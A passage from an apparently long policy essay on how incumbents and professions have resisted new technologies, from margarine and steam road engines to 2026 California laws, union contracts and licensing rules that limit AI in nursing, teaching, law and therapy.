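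They sorted all 20 technologies this way, using historical studies of productivity. Steamships, for example, count as having a close predecessor because as late as 1893 they were only 20% faster than the best sailing ships. A stricter version of the test includes only predecessors that needed large investments, such as shipyards and telegraph networks, on the grounds that scattered small producers find it harder to lobby. The table gives the results of the stricter version, after controls for income, schooling and electricity production. Each figure is the additional effect on technologies with a close, concentrated predecessor, compared with other technologies.

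| Feature of government | Estimated additional effect | Approximate change in use |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy, per point on a ten-point scale | +0.12 | +13% |
| Effective courts, per point on a ten-point scale | +0.08 | +8% |
| Military rule | −0.88 | −59% |
| Independent legislature, per point on a scale from 0 to 3 | −0.35 | −30% |

The percentages apply to technologies measured in logarithms, as most of them are. All four effects are statistically significant and have the signs the model predicts. After removing differences between technologies and periods, Comin and Hobijn calculate that lobbying accounts for about half of the remaining variation in how far technologies with a predecessor had spread.

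The result for legislatures is the least expected, because the top score goes to a legislature that controls taxation and can override a veto, which people usually consider a sign of good government. In Comin and Hobijn's reading, such a legislature answers to nobody above it and so can grant favours easily. This result is also the most robust of the four. When they use only changes within countries over time, the effect of democracy halves to 0.06 and that of military rule shrinks to −0.62, both significant only at the 7% level, while the effect of an independent legislature stays at −0.38. This check can't include courts, because the measure of courts doesn't vary over time, and the effect of courts loses significance in several other checks.

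The democracy result needs some care because, in the same regression, democracy goes with slower adoption of technologies that have no close, concentrated predecessor, by 0.10 per point. Adding this to the earlier figure gives only +0.02 for technologies that do have one. Democracies were therefore not much quicker than other countries to adopt the technologies that lobbyists had reason to fight. They were slower to adopt the rest, which the model does not explain. The military result is more convincing, because the total effect of military rule on technologies with such a predecessor is still −0.72.

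### Canal boats against trains

Comin and Hobijn illustrate their argument with railways in nineteenth-century China, which had an autocratic government and busy waterways. Where canals were available, railways cut freight costs by slightly less than half, so the canal interests still had a business worth defending. Boat owners opposed railways, as did officials who profited from shipping tax rice by canal. Opponents blew up bridges, and the authorities refused permits, kept lines off good terrain or insisted on domestic materials. By the end of the century China had 829 km of track, while Spain, with about a nineteenth of the area, had 13 times as much.

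Comparison with other countries strengthens the case, because neither autocracy nor canals alone held railways back. Portugal was about as autocratic as China for much of this period, but it had no canal network to protect and built railways much sooner. Spain was in a similar position and let railway builders import materials duty-free. Belgium had one of the longest canal networks in Europe but was also one of its most democratic countries, and its railways spread quickly.

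However, the Chinese case fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory equally well. They describe the ruling Manchu dynasty as outside conquerors who faced constant threats of disorder and put stability ahead of growth. A court that feared unrest and officials who lived off the canals would each have refused the same permits. China is not among the 23 countries in the data, so the statistical results can't show which motive mattered more.

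Comin and Hobijn's other case, Japan under military control from 1932 to 1945, is easier to read as ordinary business lobbying. Owners of older cotton mills persuaded the government to limit output, and from late 1935 newly installed spindles faced deeper cuts than old ones. Japanese telecommunications producers lobbied for limits on foreign ownership. Japan had just caught up with France in telephones per person, but fell behind again and didn't close the gap until 1960. War and its aftermath must explain some of that delay. The cotton rules are clearer evidence because they penalised new machines directly.

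Comin and Hobijn state that their test does not detect elites who block a technology to keep political power, so their estimates may understate how much blocking occurs. The largest statistical study here therefore supports the economic explanation that Acemoglu and Robinson set out to replace, but does not test their political one. It also provides little evidence about workers such as translators or radiologists. Only one of the 20 technologies, the industrial robot, is labour-saving in Comin and Hobijn's classification, and the lobbies in their model are firms defending a product.

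### What a forecaster can use

The guilds and the Japanese cotton mills contradict the strict claim that only political losers, the groups that stand to lose political power, block technology. They are consistent with a weaker claim, that a threatened group needs political power on its side but doesn't have to hold that power itself. A profession that expects to lose work to AI is therefore more likely to get its way if some official would share the benefit of a barrier or suffer for refusing one.

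Workers today can put more pressure on governments than the Luddites could. Oxford Martin School's *The robot revolution is here. Prepare for workers to revolt* points out that the Luddites had no political rights, whereas workers today can vote. In a 2017 Pew survey cited by Frey and Rahbari, 85% of American respondents favoured policies to restrict machines to hazardous work. No such national restriction followed, which suggests that a widely shared opinion has little effect on policy until a group organises around it.

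The gap in quality between AI and professionals matters too. Where AI is only somewhat better or cheaper than a professional, a costly approval rule could keep most customers with the professional for years. Where AI is far better, people will look for ways around the rule. Patients can describe their symptoms to a chatbot at home, whatever the rule for clinics. Because AI is improving quickly, some barriers that would work today may soon fail. Comin and Hobijn's finding on legislatures is also a reason not to assume that democracies with strong parliaments will resist lobbying better than others.

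The best-supported lesson is that pressure from rivals weakens resistance. Russia and Japan changed course under foreign pressure, and guilds lost power where neighbouring towns competed. Resistance to AI should therefore last longest in work that customers cannot take elsewhere. A court can insist on human lawyers without losing cases to the next state, but a town that banned AI from its call centres would probably lose them to other towns.

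## When past incumbents appealed to safety, was the danger real?

Groups that resist a new technology usually argue that it is dangerous and say less about their own losses. In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), Calestous Juma of Harvard's Belfer Center studied nearly 600 years of such disputes, from coffee to genetically engineered salmon. People mostly framed them as disputes about health, morals or the environment. Juma accepted that these concerns could be legitimate but argued that unspoken worries about money and social position often lay behind them. According to the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that favours light regulation, he also thought people often reacted to losses they expected, without much evidence that the losses were happening.

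This explains why people resist, but it doesn't show whether their warnings were true. Most of the technologies Juma chose, such as printing and refrigeration, eventually won wide acceptance, which makes their opponents look foolish. A book about asbestos and leaded petrol would leave the opposite impression. A fairer test must include some safety rules famous for working, and examine who stood to gain from each rule and what happened to the harm.

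### Butter against margarine

Margarine reached the United States in the 1870s as a cheap substitute for butter, made largely from beef fat. Dairy farmers stood to lose sales, and they warned that shops would pass margarine off as butter and that it would make people ill. They were open about their own interest. T. L. McAlpine's *Oleomargarine and Butterine*, an 1886 pamphlet, has chapters on nitric acid and unwholesomeness, and others on damage to the dairy interest and the falling price of butter.

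New York banned margarine in 1884, but the state's highest court struck the ban down as disguised protection for dairies, according to Sentient Media, an outlet critical of animal farming. In 1886 Congress taxed margarine and required packages to carry a stamp. The National Archives' *I Can't Believe It's Not Oleomargarine* (2015) describes how the tax authorities got a chemist and a microscopist to help catch offenders. Five states went further and ordered sellers to dye margarine pink, until the Supreme Court struck down such laws, according to MNopedia. In 1902 Congress raised the tax on yellow margarine to ten cents a pound.

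The fraud was real, and the National Milk Producers Federation still defends the 1886 act as consumer protection. The health warning was much weaker. American Heritage's *Time Machine* (2025) describes the early manufacturing process as fairly innocuous by the standards of meatpacking plants.

Stamps and inspections were enough to deal with fraud. The tax on yellow margarine fell on honest grocers as well as cheats, and dyeing margarine pink did nothing more for a customer who had read "margarine" on the packet. Dairies also coloured their own pale winter butter. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Tax Reform with a Side of Margarine* explains that manufacturers got round the tax by selling white margarine with separate dye, which families had to mix in themselves if they wanted it yellow.

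Margarine later became a health risk, but for a different reason than the farmers had given. In the twentieth century, manufacturers began hardening vegetable oils with a process that creates trans fats, which raise the risk of heart disease. Scientists established this only decades after Congress had repealed the tax. The tax may have prevented some heart disease by accident, but it gave manufacturers no reason to change the recipe.

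Dupré (1999), in *If It's Yellow, It Must Be Butter*, writes that margarine was treated more harshly than any other food in the world. The federal tax lasted until 1950, and Wisconsin kept its restrictions until 1967. Repeal came after margarine makers started using more American crops, especially soybeans, which left Midwestern politicians with farmers on both sides of the issue. New evidence about safety had little to do with it. According to a Cato Institute review of Juma's book, the dairy industry had pressed the president of Iowa State College to suppress a pamphlet favourable to margarine by economists around Theodore Schultz, who later won a Nobel prize.

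### Edison and alternating current

Thomas Edison's company sold direct current at about 110 volts, which could serve customers only within a mile or so of the power station. In 1886 George Westinghouse began selling alternating current (AC). Transformers could raise AC's voltage to send it long distances and lower it again near the customer, so one station could supply a much larger area through thinner copper wires. Edison risked losing the market he had created.

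Edison warned that alternating current (AC) would kill people. In 1888 an electrician named Harold Brown tried to prove this on a dog at Columbia College in New York. The dog survived direct current of up to 1,000 volts, and then Brown killed it with 330 volts of AC. Some of the audience objected that the earlier shocks had weakened it. The next year the *New York Sun* published letters showing that Brown had been working with Edison's company.

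Despite the poor experiment, Brown and Edison had a point. At the frequencies used in homes, it can take several times less AC than direct current to disrupt the heart. In October 1889 a crowd watched a lineman, John Feeks, die in the wires above a Manhattan street. But much of the danger in the streets came from high voltage on badly insulated overhead wires, and some companies also lit street lamps with direct current at thousands of volts.

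Edison wrote that burying the wires would only move the deaths into manholes and houses, and that he would like to prohibit AC entirely. Brown wanted to cap AC at 300 volts, which would have removed its advantage over long distances. Their campaign won very little. Edison testified for a voltage limit in Virginia in 1890, but the bill failed. New York cut down dangerous wires and moved them underground, and engineers improved the insulation. In 1892 Edison's company merged with a competitor that made AC equipment to form General Electric, which sold AC itself.

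### Who wanted the red flag?

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required a man carrying a red flag to walk ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle. Parliamentary records cast doubt on the common story, given in The Independent (2015), that the act followed intense lobbying by railways and the operators of horse-drawn carriages.

An 1861 act let the Home Secretary restrict steam engines wherever local authorities showed that they were a danger or a nuisance. The Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, told the Commons that his orders usually confined engines to the hours between ten or eleven at night and six or seven in the morning (Hansard, 26 April 1865). The historian John Agnew explains that farmers under such an order could not move a steam plough by road between fields in daylight. Lord Kinnaird, whose farms lay five miles apart, told the Lords that the restriction would force him to give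 up his two machines.

Three MPs therefore brought in a bill ["for agricultural and other purposes"](Hansard, 9 March 1865).

The bill took the power to ban engines away from the Home Secretary and replaced it with fixed precautions. Each engine needed three attendants, one walking ahead to warn riders. The speed limit fell from ten miles an hour to four in the country, and from five to two in towns. Opponents mostly complained that the bill was too lenient. According to Hansard, the record of Parliament's debates, Lord Carnarvon told the Lords that it removed valuable safeguards, and Mr Greenwood tried to stop it at its last stage in the Commons, arguing that unrestricted engines would ruin the roads.

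Most of the documented lobbying came from people who wanted engines on the roads. Agnew's notes mention a delegation to Grey that opposed the daytime bans, and list the engine maker Thomas Aveling at a meeting the same month. Railways or coach owners may have lobbied in private, but no peer in the Lords debate cited them as a motive for the bill.

The evidence of obstruction is better for the 1830s, when inventors ran steam carriages for passengers. A Victorian magazine article in Dickens Journals Online describes a service between Gloucester and Cheltenham that covered nine miles in under an hour. Somebody spread a thick layer of stones on the road, and the tolls rose above the carriage's receipts. *Technological Failures in the History of Capitalism* reports a consensus that discriminatory tolls put steam carriages out of business, but asks whether they would ever have been cheaper than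 stagecoaches. Värjö's *Höyryvaunu* mostly blames unreliable components. The villains in the popular account of 1865 may come from this earlier dispute.

Grey said that fatal accidents had occurred. But MPs argued over whether the man with the red flag should walk just in front of the engine, 60 yards ahead or 100 yards ahead, and none of them offered a measurement. In 1877, an MP arguing for reform cited evidence that a select committee had taken in 1873. He said that even hostile witnesses had admitted that horses soon got used to engines, and that the red flag itself frightened them. Another MP replied that 12 of the 15 witnesses had an interest in promoting the engines, as Hansard records.

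Parliament dropped the compulsory flag in 1878 but still required somebody to walk ahead of the vehicle. When light motor cars arrived in the 1890s, they fell under rules written for engines of up to 14 tons, and Parliament exempted them only in 1896. The 1865 act probably made roads more usable for farmers when it passed, but it held back cars thirty years later.

### Couplers that stopped crushing railway workers

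American railway workers had an obvious interest in safety. To join two wagons with the usual "link and pin" coupler, a man had to guide the parts together by hand as the wagons met. Employers sometimes judged a man's experience by how many fingers he had lost. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993) reports that one in nine trainmen was injured in 1893 and one in 115 died.

The unions campaigned for a law, and the locomotive engineers' union, BLET, still lists it among its achievements. Reformers also supported it, as did manufacturers with patented couplers to sell. Economists call this mixture of moral and commercial backers "bootleggers and Baptists". The railroads generally opposed regulation because of the cost, although conflicting state laws later persuaded some that a national standard would be better.

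The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required couplers that locked on impact and that workers could release without going between the wagons. It also required power brakes, which reduced the need for brakemen to run along the roofs of moving trains. The unions therefore supported equipment that could put some of their members out of work. Regulators extended the railroads' deadline for couplers from January 1898 to August 1900.

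McDonald gives yearly casualties from coupling and uncoupling, from which the rates below follow:

| Year | Trainmen employed | Killed | Injured | Killed per 1,000 | Injured per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.7 | 49 |
| 1899 | 178,851 | 180 | 5,055 | 1.0 | 28 |
| 1901 | 209,043 | 163 | 2,377 | 0.8 | 11 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.7 | 11 |

The fall from 1893 to 1908 overstates what the law achieved. Injuries dropped by more than a third in the first year, long before the deadline, when an economic depression was reducing traffic. The change between 1899 and 1901 is more convincing, because injuries more than halved as the final deadline passed, even though the number of trainmen grew by 17%. Deaths fell much less over those two years. McDonald warns that reporting improved over the period, which would make the real decline larger than the recorded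 one.

Congress strengthened the act in 1903 and 1910, and its requirements for couplers and brakes survive in current US law.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. DuPont resisted broad controls and asked for stronger evidence for more than a decade, though it promised to stop making CFCs if the evidence became convincing.

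In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The following year DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs. It had commercial reasons. If the United States was going to restrict CFCs anyway, a treaty would bind DuPont's European competitors too. Substitutes would also sell for more than CFCs, and few companies had the laboratories to develop them.

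Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production by the end of the century. DuPont still wasn't ready to abandon the business. In early March 1988, its chairman told three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Less than two weeks later, a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere, and by the end of the month DuPont had announced it would phase out CFCs. Profit doesn't easily explain the timing, because the company's prospects for selling substitutes had hardly changed in those three weeks.

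Later amendments turned the cut into a ban. The amount of ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere has been falling since the 1990s, and in 2022 the protocol's scientific panel expected the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066. Some of the substitutes that DuPont and others sold turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down.

### A third person in the cockpit

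The dispute over airline crews is closer to today's arguments about AI, because it concerned whether automation could safely replace a skilled person. Older jets carried two pilots and a flight engineer, who managed the aircraft's systems. In August 1980 the US aviation regulator, the FAA, certified the new DC-9-80 airliner for a crew of two. The pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), objected. Flight engineers stood to lose their jobs and pilots to lose cockpit seats, while airlines and manufacturers stood to save money.

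The union argued that a third crew member could help spot nearby aircraft, assist when the workload peaked, and cover for a pilot who collapsed. It also said automated systems were less reliable than manufacturers claimed. Supporters of two-person crews replied that automation had reduced the workload and that a third person with little to do could become bored and distract the others.

President Reagan appointed a three-member task force in March 1981 and gave it 120 days. In *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) describe how they recruited experts from NASA and the Air Force who had no stake in the answer, held ten days of public hearings and rode in cockpits with crews of both sizes.

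The existing studies were of limited use, since most supported the position of whoever produced them. Boeing found that jets with two-person crews had a better safety record. A critic at Western Airlines recalculated the figures using official accident causes and found the reverse. In a 1969 study, United Air Lines and ALPA reported that the third crew member spotted more traffic than either pilot. Individual pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to. The task force compiled its own accident data, but complained that the records were scattered and inconsistent.

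It concluded unanimously that the DC-9-80 was safe with two people and that adding a third "would not be justified in the interest of safety". Two-person crews had a safety record at least as good as that of three-person crews. In 1980 they flew 42% of scheduled passenger departures, and no US scheduled passenger flight had a fatal accident that year. One year without a fatal accident doesn't show which crew size is safer, but two-person crews had been flying jets since the mid-1960s.

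McLucas and colleagues rejected the idea that the union cared only about jobs. They thought crew size had become a rallying point for other worries, some of which mattered more. They agreed that crews faced too many distractions and that collision risk needed attention, but recommended addressing both directly through collision-avoidance systems, better air traffic control and fewer calls from the cabin to the cockpit, all of which would help a crew of any size.

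Some airlines had flown the Boeing 737 with three people in the cockpit since the late 1960s, but by 1981 all but two of its operators flew it with a crew of two. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* says that Boeing originally required three crew members, whereas the task force says that regulators had certified the aircraft for two from the start. Two-person crews then became the norm on new airliners.

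The union is now making a similar argument about the second pilot, and this time a regulator has found in its favour. Manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. The European regulator concluded that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", according to ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025). ALPA has had much the same interest in both disputes, so we can't use that interest to judge which of its warnings to believe.

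### What separates the useful rules from the protective ones

Every campaign cited at least one real danger, even the campaign against margarine, which some shops sold as butter. The cases differ more in how well anyone could check the danger and in what the rule did about it.

| Case | Could people measure the danger? | Did an independent body check it? | What did the rule do? | How long did it last? |
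|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margarine | Fraud, yes; illness, poorly | Government chemists checked for fraud only | Taxed a rival product and restricted its colour | 64 years federally; until 1967 in Wisconsin |
| Alternating current | Yes | Not in Brown's experiments | Would have capped the voltage | Virginia's bill failed |
| Road locomotives | Partly; nobody counted accidents systematically | A committee did in 1873, but with mostly interested witnesses | Set speed limits and required a person to walk ahead | 31 years for light vehicles |
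| Railway couplers | Yes, by counting casualties | Federal regulators collected the figures | Required coupling without going between wagons | Still in force, in updated form |
| CFCs | Yes, by measuring ozone and chlorine | Yes, several scientific teams | Limited production, then ended it | Still in force |
| Third crew member | Partly, from accident records | Yes, a presidential task force | Would have reserved a seat for a third person | The task force rejected it in 1981 |

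Measurement alone doesn't separate good rules from bad ones. Brown could measure what voltage killed a dog, and a chemist could identify margarine. Measurement was more useful when people continued it after the rule took effect, as they did with coupling injuries and ozone. Nobody could say how many lives were saved by requiring a man to walk ahead of each vehicle, so Parliament had little evidence when it considered whether to keep the requirement.

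Independent checking is a better guide to whether a danger is real. The casualty figures behind the coupler law came from the railroads, which had no reason to exaggerate them. British and American government scientists studied the ozone layer, and DuPont changed its position when their results came in. The task force's findings helped settle the argument over flight engineers. The dairy industry, by contrast, tried to suppress an unwelcome study. A group deserves more trust if it says in advance what evidence would change its mind and then accepts that evidence.

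The form of the rule also matters. The coupler law set the result that nobody should have to step between wagons, and any manufacturer could meet it with a better design. A rule requiring a flight engineer would have preserved the job however good the automation became. Laws that require a human to make a decision have the same weakness. If a law instead capped the share of dangerous prescriptions a hospital could let through, the hospital could use a pharmacist, an AI model or both, and change the mix as the model improved.

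However, the coupler law and the Montreal Protocol also replaced old technologies that were already hurting people or the atmosphere, while the rules on margarine and AC restrained new ones, as many proposed AI rules would. It may be easier to regulate well when harm has been accumulating for years, in which case the design of the rules deserves less of the credit.

These six chosen cases also cannot show how often a threatened group's warnings turn out to be true. Margarine and the red flag are famous because they seem absurd, and the Montreal Protocol because it worked, while thousands of ordinary safety rules have no popular story.

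Requiring measured harm could also mislead regulators about rare disasters, which produce no casualty figures until they happen. Measuring the causes of a danger may partly solve this problem. Governments agreed to the ozone treaty without waiting to count additional skin cancers, because scientists could measure the thinning ozone that would cause them. Tests of whether an AI model can help an untrained person make a dangerous virus could give a similar early warning, provided that neither the developer nor its competitors control the results.

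## Which professions will resist, and what have they already won?

The occupations most exposed to AI have not done the most to restrain it. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson et al., 2025), a Microsoft study, matched 200,000 conversations with the company's chatbot to the tasks that make up each occupation. Interpreters and translators were the most exposed, and they have won very few rules in their favour. American dockworkers do mostly physical work, yet their contract keeps fully automated machinery out of ports from Maine to Texas.

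Job prospects for junior programmers have also worsened, with little resistance. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from a large payroll company and found that by July 2025 employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Higher interest rates may explain part of the fall. People who never got a first job have no employer to strike against, and they usually have no union to represent them.

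### What a threatened profession needs

A licensing requirement is probably the most useful asset for a profession resisting AI, because it already blocks anyone without a licence. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains that only a licensed natural person may practise medicine in the state, so AI may not diagnose or treat patients there. Doctors had this protection long before anyone drafted an AI bill, while programmers have no similar requirement that they could extend to AI.

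Unions matter because they pay for lobbyists and draft bills. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 10% of US employees belonged to a union in 2024, but in education and library jobs the share was about 32%. The power of a strike varies even more between professions. When the International Longshoremen's Association closed the Atlantic and Gulf ports in October 2024, employers raised their pay offer after three days. If translators stopped work, many of their clients would use software instead.

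Public trust helps a profession present rules about its own work as public safety rules. In Gallup's late 2024 survey, 76% of Americans rated the honesty and ethics of nurses highly, while fewer than one in five said the same of lawyers. Lawyers can manage without that trust because judges, who are mostly former lawyers, decide who may appear in court.

| Occupation | Licence that reserves the work | Union or guild | Can a strike do quick damage? | Main result so far |
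|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | Yes | Strong in some states | Yes | Sponsored a California law on clinical AI |
| Doctors | Yes | Weak, but with influential associations | Seldom tried | Protected by older licensing law |
| Lawyers | Yes | Few unions, but bar associations and courts | No | Duties to check AI output |
| Teachers and lecturers | Partly | Strong | Yes | California laws reserving posts for people |
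| Actors and screenwriters | No | Strong | Yes, over several months | Consent, credit and pay terms |
| Dockworkers | No | Very strong | Yes, within days | Contractual ban on full automation |
| Lorry drivers | Only a driving licence | Mixed | Sometimes | Bills passed in California, then vetoed |
| Translators | Rarely | Weak | No | Human review in some health settings |
| Junior programmers | No | Very weak | No | None |

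Licensed professions can take opposite sides on limiting AI. The California Nurses Association, a union, sponsored AB 1979, a bill to limit AI in clinical work. The Medical Board listed the California Dental Association, the California Radiological Society and America's Physician Groups among the opponents, though the last two would have accepted an amended bill. Many doctors and dentists own a share of their practice and earn more if a program helps them get through more patients, while a nurse on a hospital salary doesn't. This could explain why the radiologists' society opposed the bill even though radiologists have heard for a decade that AI will replace them. The split matches who can share in the gains, one of the questions from Acemoglu and Robinson's models, better than it matches any ranking of jobs by exposure.

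### What the California laws forbid

California has enacted more of these rules than most places. In late summer 2026, its legislators sent Governor Gavin Newsom more than 20 AI bills. *California lawmakers send sweeping slate of AI bills to governor* (Miller, 2026) notes that the bills regulate AI sector by sector and aim to keep humans legally responsible for important decisions. The nine laws below concern work and the professions. Two of them date from before September.

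| Law | Sponsor | Signed in 2026 | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2148 | CFT, a teachers' union | 30 June | School employees and contractors must be natural persons |
| SB 928 | California Faculty Association; California Federation of Labor Unions | 27 August | California State University faculty must be persons |
| AB 1609 | CWA, a communications workers' union | By 30 September | Customers can reach a human agent within 15 minutes |
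| AB 1979 | California Nurses Association | 30 September | AI may not independently do clinical work that needs a licence |
| SB 947 | Labor federation; Teamsters | 30 September | No dismissal or discipline based solely on an automated system |
| SB 951 | Labor federation | 30 September | Notices of mass layoffs must disclose the role of AI |
| AB 1331 | Labor federation; Teamsters | 30 September | No monitoring of employees in workplace bathrooms |
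| AB 1883 | Labor federation; Teamsters | 30 September | No AI tools that infer employees' emotions or collect neural data |
| SB 574 | Its author, Senator Thomas Umberg | 30 September | Lawyers may not delegate the practice of law to AI |

The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) called its package the strongest set of AI guardrails in the country. It may be, but its provisions are narrower than that description suggests.

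The March version of AB 1979 banned AI from any activity that needs a licensed professional's judgement, according to the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026). A later draft barred clinical decisions based solely on a program's output, but legislators deleted that provision in July, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The final text, posted as *AB 1979* (2026) by the legislation tracker GovBuddy, requires hospitals and clinics to take "reasonable steps" so that a professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when AI informs a patient's care.

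That wording does not require anyone to review a particular output. A hospital could send a nurse 200 automated recommendations in a shift and argue that she was free to overrule each of them. The firmer part of the law forbids using AI to perform, on its own, any clinical function that legally requires a licence, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. This largely repeats existing law for doctors, but the ban on directing unlicensed staff may be the most valuable clause for nurses, since it stops a hospital from replacing a nurse with a cheaper assistant who follows a program's instructions.

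The final version also weakened enforcement by dropping the July draft's penalties for hospitals and clinics under their own licensing laws. It leaves medical boards to discipline physicians, and licensing boards to seek injunctions against unlicensed practice. The California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026) lists the association as neutral on the amended bill. The association had earlier opposed the bill because, as Farouk wrote in *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, the bill failed to distinguish AI that informs clinical decisions from AI that replaces them. Health chatbots sold to consumers must now follow medical privacy rules, but the law doesn't restrict their advice.

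Two short California laws define education employees as natural persons. GovBuddy's *AB 2148* (2026) shows that the public school law covers staff from teachers to school nurses, as well as contractors who perform services in schools. Local News Matters' *New California law ensures K-12 students are being taught by humans* (2026) reports that the first version of AB 2148 would also have stopped schools from requiring staff to use educational technology. SB 928 covers California State University employees, including librarians, counsellors and coaches, and GovBuddy's *SB 928* (2026) shows that it expressly lets them use AI tools.

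SB 928 passed the Assembly 74 to 0, partly because it cost nobody much money. Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* (2026) found few examples of the university trying to replace faculty with AI. The union acted early, after the university signed a large contract with OpenAI without the faculty's consent. A ban is easiest to pass before employers start saving money from what it forbids. However, SB 928 sets no minimum number of lecturers, so it would not stop the university from naming one professor as the instructor of 2,000 students and leaving most of the teaching to a program.

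SB 947 covers the use of algorithms to decide whom to fire, not the replacement of workers with algorithms. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer that relies mainly on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone must have a person corroborate the decision, and must tell the employee afterwards. The reviewer may use the same data as the system, and so could miss an error in that data. The penalty is $500 per violation, and the law applies from July 2027. Newsom vetoed a broader version in 2025, partly over "unfocused notification requirements", as quoted in HR Dive.

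A union contract can waive SB 947 if it provides its own protection against management by algorithm. An employer that wants freedom to use its software therefore has to offer the union something in return, while non-union workers get the statutory minimum.

SB 951 lost most of its original contents before it became law. The California Legislature's *SB 951* describes a version that let displaced workers bid first on other jobs at the firm and protected them from dismissal without cause during a 60-day notice period. Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951*. The final law, set out in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), requires employers to add details about AI to the notices they already had to send before a mass layoff. Employers must send these notices when they lay off 50 or more workers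 within 30 days at a site with at least 75. A firm that lays off 40 people or stops hiring juniors does not have to send one. The state must study hiring separately and report by January 2028.

The surveillance laws also became narrower. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331* shows that AB 1331 once covered locker rooms, break rooms and cafeterias, but the version in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) covers only bathrooms. In May, the California Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026) still included limits on facial recognition and on inferences from gait, which AB 1883 has since lost. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) bans AI tools that infer emotions or collect neural data, with penalties of up to $500. An amendment also removed workers' right to sue on their own behalf, according to the California Hospital Association's *AB 1883 (Bryan, D-Los Angeles)*. Both laws protect privacy and dignity but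 don't directly save jobs.

SB 574, the law on legal practice, had the easiest passage. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574* listed no known opposition in January, and the Senate passed the bill 39–0. No lawyers' association sponsored it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) attributes the bill to a steady stream of cases in which lawyers and judges relied carelessly on wrong AI output. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) requires lawyers to take reasonable steps to verify what AI produces, personally check every citation they file, and tell the court when they have used AI in a document. It also bars arbitrators from delegating any part of a decision to generative AI. That last rule is aimed at a competitor. The law firm Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) concluded that an earlier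 draft would have kept an existing AI arbitrator out of California cases.

The professions have won the right to keep a person in certain posts, along with several checks on employers, but very little control over how much of the work AI does. Legislators removed most of the provisions that would have cost large employers money in 2027.

### Therapists, actors, dockworkers and drivers

Illinois went further than California on therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make therapeutic decisions by itself. Fines run up to $10,000 per violation. The state's social workers' association supported the law, which is a clear case of blocking. The act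 does little about general-purpose chatbots, which many people confide in even though nobody sells them as therapy.

Film and television workers used contracts instead. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023 and won terms under which AI cannot count as a writer and studios cannot force writers to use it. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won a rule that studios must get an actor's consent and pay the actor before using a digital replica. These agreements limit how studios use AI but do not ban it. They ran until May and June 2026, so the unions have to win the protections again in each new contract to keep them.

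SAG-AFTRA's video game agreement of July 2025, which followed a strike of almost a year, lets performers suspend their consent to new digital replica material during a strike. This helps the union enforce the rest of the contract, which it would have no means of doing if a studio could keep producing actors' voices while they were on strike.

The dockworkers' contract, ratified in February 2025, runs until September 2030. It keeps a ban on fully automated equipment and permits semi-automated cranes on terms that protect jobs. The union argued mainly about jobs, so the contract is hardly a safety rule. In 1960, West Coast dockworkers instead accepted new machinery in return for a fund that paid for early retirement and guaranteed wages. Employers kept their promise to the union, which could still close the ports.

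Drivers have had less success. The Teamsters backed a California bill, AB 316, that would have required a trained human in every self-driving lorry over 10,000 pounds. The state Senate passed it 36–2 in 2023, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, saying that regulators already had the authority they needed. He vetoed a similar bill, AB 2286, in 2024. Legislators in Massachusetts and city councillors in Boston proposed requiring human operators for autonomous vehicles in 2025, but neither proposal had passed by the end of that year.

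Weak lobbying is unlikely to explain the vetoes, because the same union co-sponsored three of California's 2026 laws. Requiring a human in every cab would remove most of the savings that make driverless freight worth developing, and companies can run their lorries in Texas instead. Both were reasons for a governor to refuse, and neither applied to a rule about bathrooms.

### Does a human decision make AI safer?

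The official case for AB 1979 relies partly on an experiment that undermines it. The bill's author cited a 2023 study in which a biased model cut clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73% to 62%. The figures match those in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), which tested 457 clinicians on written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. A normal model raised accuracy by about three percentage points. But clinicians also often followed models that the researchers had made faulty, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Explanations of the model's reasoning didn't significantly help them spot the fault.

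All those clinicians were licensed and had the final say. The experiment supports testing models before hospitals buy them, but it gives little reason to rely on clinicians to catch the errors. The author conceded as much, adding that a human in the loop is "not a panacea".

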